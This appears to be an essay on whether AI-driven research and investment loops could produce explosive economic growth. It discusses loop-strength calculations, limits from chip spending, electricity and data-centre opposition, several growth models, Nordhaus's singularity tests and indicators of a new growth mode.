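The six years can't be taken literally, like any date at which a model reaches infinity. The simulation also assumes that software research is already fully automated when the six years begin. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Most economists who expect slow growth doubt that AI will do so.

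Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes another common assumption. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the number rises from ten to twenty or from one billion to two billion. But extra researchers, human or machine, help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time, and combine the results. That gets harder as the number grows, and estimates from human teams provide no information about teams of billions. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, so the objection is mainly about its timing.

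### Revenue that buys chips

A version of the economic loop already runs inside AI companies. Todd estimates that the leading companies' computing power grows by a factor of three to four each year, and their revenue by a factor of four to five. Doubling the number of chips could more than double revenue, because a company can serve twice as many customers and training on more chips makes each model more useful.

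How much would this have to add for growth to accelerate? In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up, but they leave the economic part uncalibrated. With their figures for 2026, and assuming that computing power takes two-thirds of research budgets, the sum is roughly:

total loop strength = 0.56 + 6.5y + 4.3y

Here y is the proportional rise in output when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first term is the research loop. The second covers output that pays for larger training runs, and the third covers output that pays for more computing power in research. The formula leaves out data and assumes that yearly additions to the stock of chips rise in proportion to output. For the total to pass 1, each point would have to raise output by about 4% (y ≈ 0.04).

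The results differ greatly depending on whether "output" means one company's revenue or a whole economy's production. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year, so each point corresponds to about 7% more revenue. Measured by revenue, the companies would already be past the threshold.

That conclusion is too strong. Revenue also grows because more customers discover what existing models can do, and because companies have more chips to serve them. Investors, rather than customers, pay for most of what AI companies spend, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn later, and those expectations could change.

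The value of y looks tiny for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If AI gained 45 points in that time, each point would raise output by about 0.02%, which would add about 0.002 to the total loop strength. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37%, although more large firms were using AI agents widely.

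The executives could be underestimating AI, and output statistics miss some of its value. An experiment on how much people would have to be paid to give up chatbots suggests that users gain considerably more from them than companies earn. But companies can't use that extra value to buy chips, because users don't pay them for it.

### How long can AI spending outgrow the economy?

AI companies can expand quickly despite this because they are still a small part of the economy. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Their combined revenue is a little over 0.1% of world output. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about four years.

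Spending on equipment is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate of growth, their spending would exceed the current annual output of the United States within seven years. The growth in spending therefore has to slow unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the reasons why AI progress might slow.

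Electricity could become scarce sooner than money. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. At full capacity, it would use about 0.2% of the electricity in the United States. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, far faster than any country has ever expanded its power supply, although newer chips do more computation per watt.

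Developers also need permission to build data centres. Local opposition led them to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. That is small compared with one year's capital spending, so opposition has so far only slightly weakened the link from money to computing power.

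### When algorithms speed up and output doesn't

Even if none of these limits mattered, AI research could accelerate without changing the economy much, because the research loop needs only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output.

If AI gets better mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, it might improve algorithms extremely fast while learning little about running a building site or calming an angry customer. Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if the gains they get from better algorithms don't shrink too quickly.

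Suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.1, but each 1% improvement in algorithms weakens the link from algorithms to broad capabilities by 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues' condition subtracts the second effect from the first, which gives 0.9. By the time algorithms are a thousand times as efficient, they are improving twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing half as fast. Someone who measured only the AI research loop would see the acceleration and miss the slower growth in AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy.

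Software, mathematics and parts of chemistry could advance rapidly while messier work hardly changed. Such a narrow acceleration would still add to total output, but it would add less the more that tasks depend on one another. Software makes up about 2% of American output. If other tasks can't easily replace it or be replaced by it, even an unlimited supply of software would raise total output by only about 2%.

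Todd compares this outcome with electric light, which changed daily life but didn't lead people to buy ever more lamps. He also describes how a narrow acceleration could suddenly become broad. Ten million AI researchers might improve algorithms inside a data centre while life outside went on as usual. Within a year there could be 300 million, by then better than people at most work, and companies could have them design robots and chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more specific route, in which AI systems that are good only at optimisation discover a way for models to learn on the job from few examples.

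The models don't determine whether gains from faster AI research would spread to the whole economy. That depends on how AI systems learn skills that are hard to test, and there is little evidence about that.

### What models of the whole economy find

Economists have built models that include both AI and the rest of the economy, with results that range from barely visible to explosive.

| Model | Main assumption | Result | Doubling time of output |
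|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | AI starts with 10% of tasks, and reinvestment in chips automates more | Growth of 20% a year after 5 years, 50% after 15 | 3.8 years, then 1.7 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow projection | Tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Little changed |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | Machines improve at every task as computer chips have | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 | 5.7 years |
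| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Infinity within six years | Shrinks towards zero |

*GATE* follows the economic loop most closely. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the higher output attracts more investment. The model also allows for slowly improving tasks, the difficulty of investing quickly, limits on energy and the heat that computers give off. Even so, by Todd's account of its default results, output doubles within five years and is 30 times as large after 15, when there are 500 billion AI workers. Reinvestment in chips is enough to produce these results, even if AI doesn't improve its own algorithms faster and faster. But the results assume that more computing power keeps automating tasks until very little is left for people to do.

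That assumption also explains much of the agreement among models that predict explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude from their review that fully automating production would dramatically speed up growth, even if people still did all the research. Todd similarly points out that most models predicting little change treat AI as a tool that helps workers, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid in a model where AI can replace workers.

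Jones and Tonetti put both possibilities into one model. Automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but tasks that still need people slow the process. When they set the model's parameters to match past automation, growth speeds up only gradually, though Jones says it "could indeed explode."

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a model of automation and growth. In its fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, more than three times today's rate. The blogger expects at least 30% instead, because he thinks automation will come sooner. The same model can also produce almost no change by 2040. The result depends on how quickly machines get better at the tasks they now do badly, and past automation is a weak guide to that if AI improves at those tasks at a different rate than earlier machines did.

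Jones also bases his case for patience on history. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps those inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while longer. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses his latest essay, endorses the slower timetable but accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

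### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for evidence of such an acceleration. His tests start with how well computing can replace other inputs. Suppose the price of computing halves. If businesses then use three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and computing's share of the economy grows. If they use only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and its share shrinks even though they use more of it.

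In the first case, falling prices eventually make computing such a large part of the economy that overall growth approaches the growth of computing. In the second case, slowly improving inputs hold growth back, as in Baumol's argument. Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity was speeding up, whether capital's share of income was rising, and whether information technology was becoming a larger part of the capital stock, among other signs.

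Most of his tests found no sign of an approaching singularity, and productivity growth in particular was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been about a century away.

According to Jones's 2026 figures, information technology has earned roughly 3% to 4.5% of value added in the American economy since 1985. Businesses use vastly more computing than in 1985, but prices have fallen about as fast as use has grown. On Nordhaus's reasoning, computing has so far behaved like an input that others can't easily replace, which counts against an approaching singularity.

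The tests have a weakness as early warnings, because they measure computing as people have used it until now. If chips can do an accountant's work, rather than just run programs that the accountant uses, replacing labour could become much easier without any sign of it in data from 1985 to 2025.

### Signs of a new growth mode

Another change as large as the one from farming to industry would cut the doubling time of world output from 19 years to just over five months, and output would grow almost fivefold each year. In the table, only the model that reaches infinity grows that fast by 2040. A more modest test is growth five times as fast as today's, and the table shows roughly what that would require.

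| Sign | Latest reading | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019 | 20% a year |
| Share of output from a sector that grows 50% a year | A little over 0.1%, counting Anthropic and OpenAI | 36%, if the rest grows by 3% |
| Extra output per point on the Epoch index | 0.02%, from executives' forecasts | 1% at today's pace of AI progress |
| Information technology's share of American value added | 3% to 4.5% | Tens of per cent |
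| Capital's share of income | A little over a third | Near 100% if machines do all the work |
| Growth of electricity supply | A few per cent a year | 20% a year, unless output needs less energy |
| Main source of money for AI chips | Investors | Revenue from customers |
| Interest rates after inflation | No sign that markets expect faster growth, according to Todd | About 20%, if they equal the growth rate as in von Neumann's theory |

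A 1% gain in output per index point would be enough for growth of 20% a year while AI kept improving at its present pace, but not for the acceleration to sustain itself. That would take about 4% per point, on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. A stronger research loop would lower this requirement. At a research loop strength of 0.9, about 1% per point would be enough for both 20% growth and self-sustaining acceleration.

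Some of these signs would appear years before others. Spending on chips would rise first, because investors can pay for them as soon as they expect AI to be profitable. Electricity supply and revenue would then have to grow for the spending to continue. Growth in total output would speed up last. If an automated sector made up 1% of output and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 3%, total growth would be about 3.5% in the first year and 6% after five years, and would take nearly eleven years to reach 20%.
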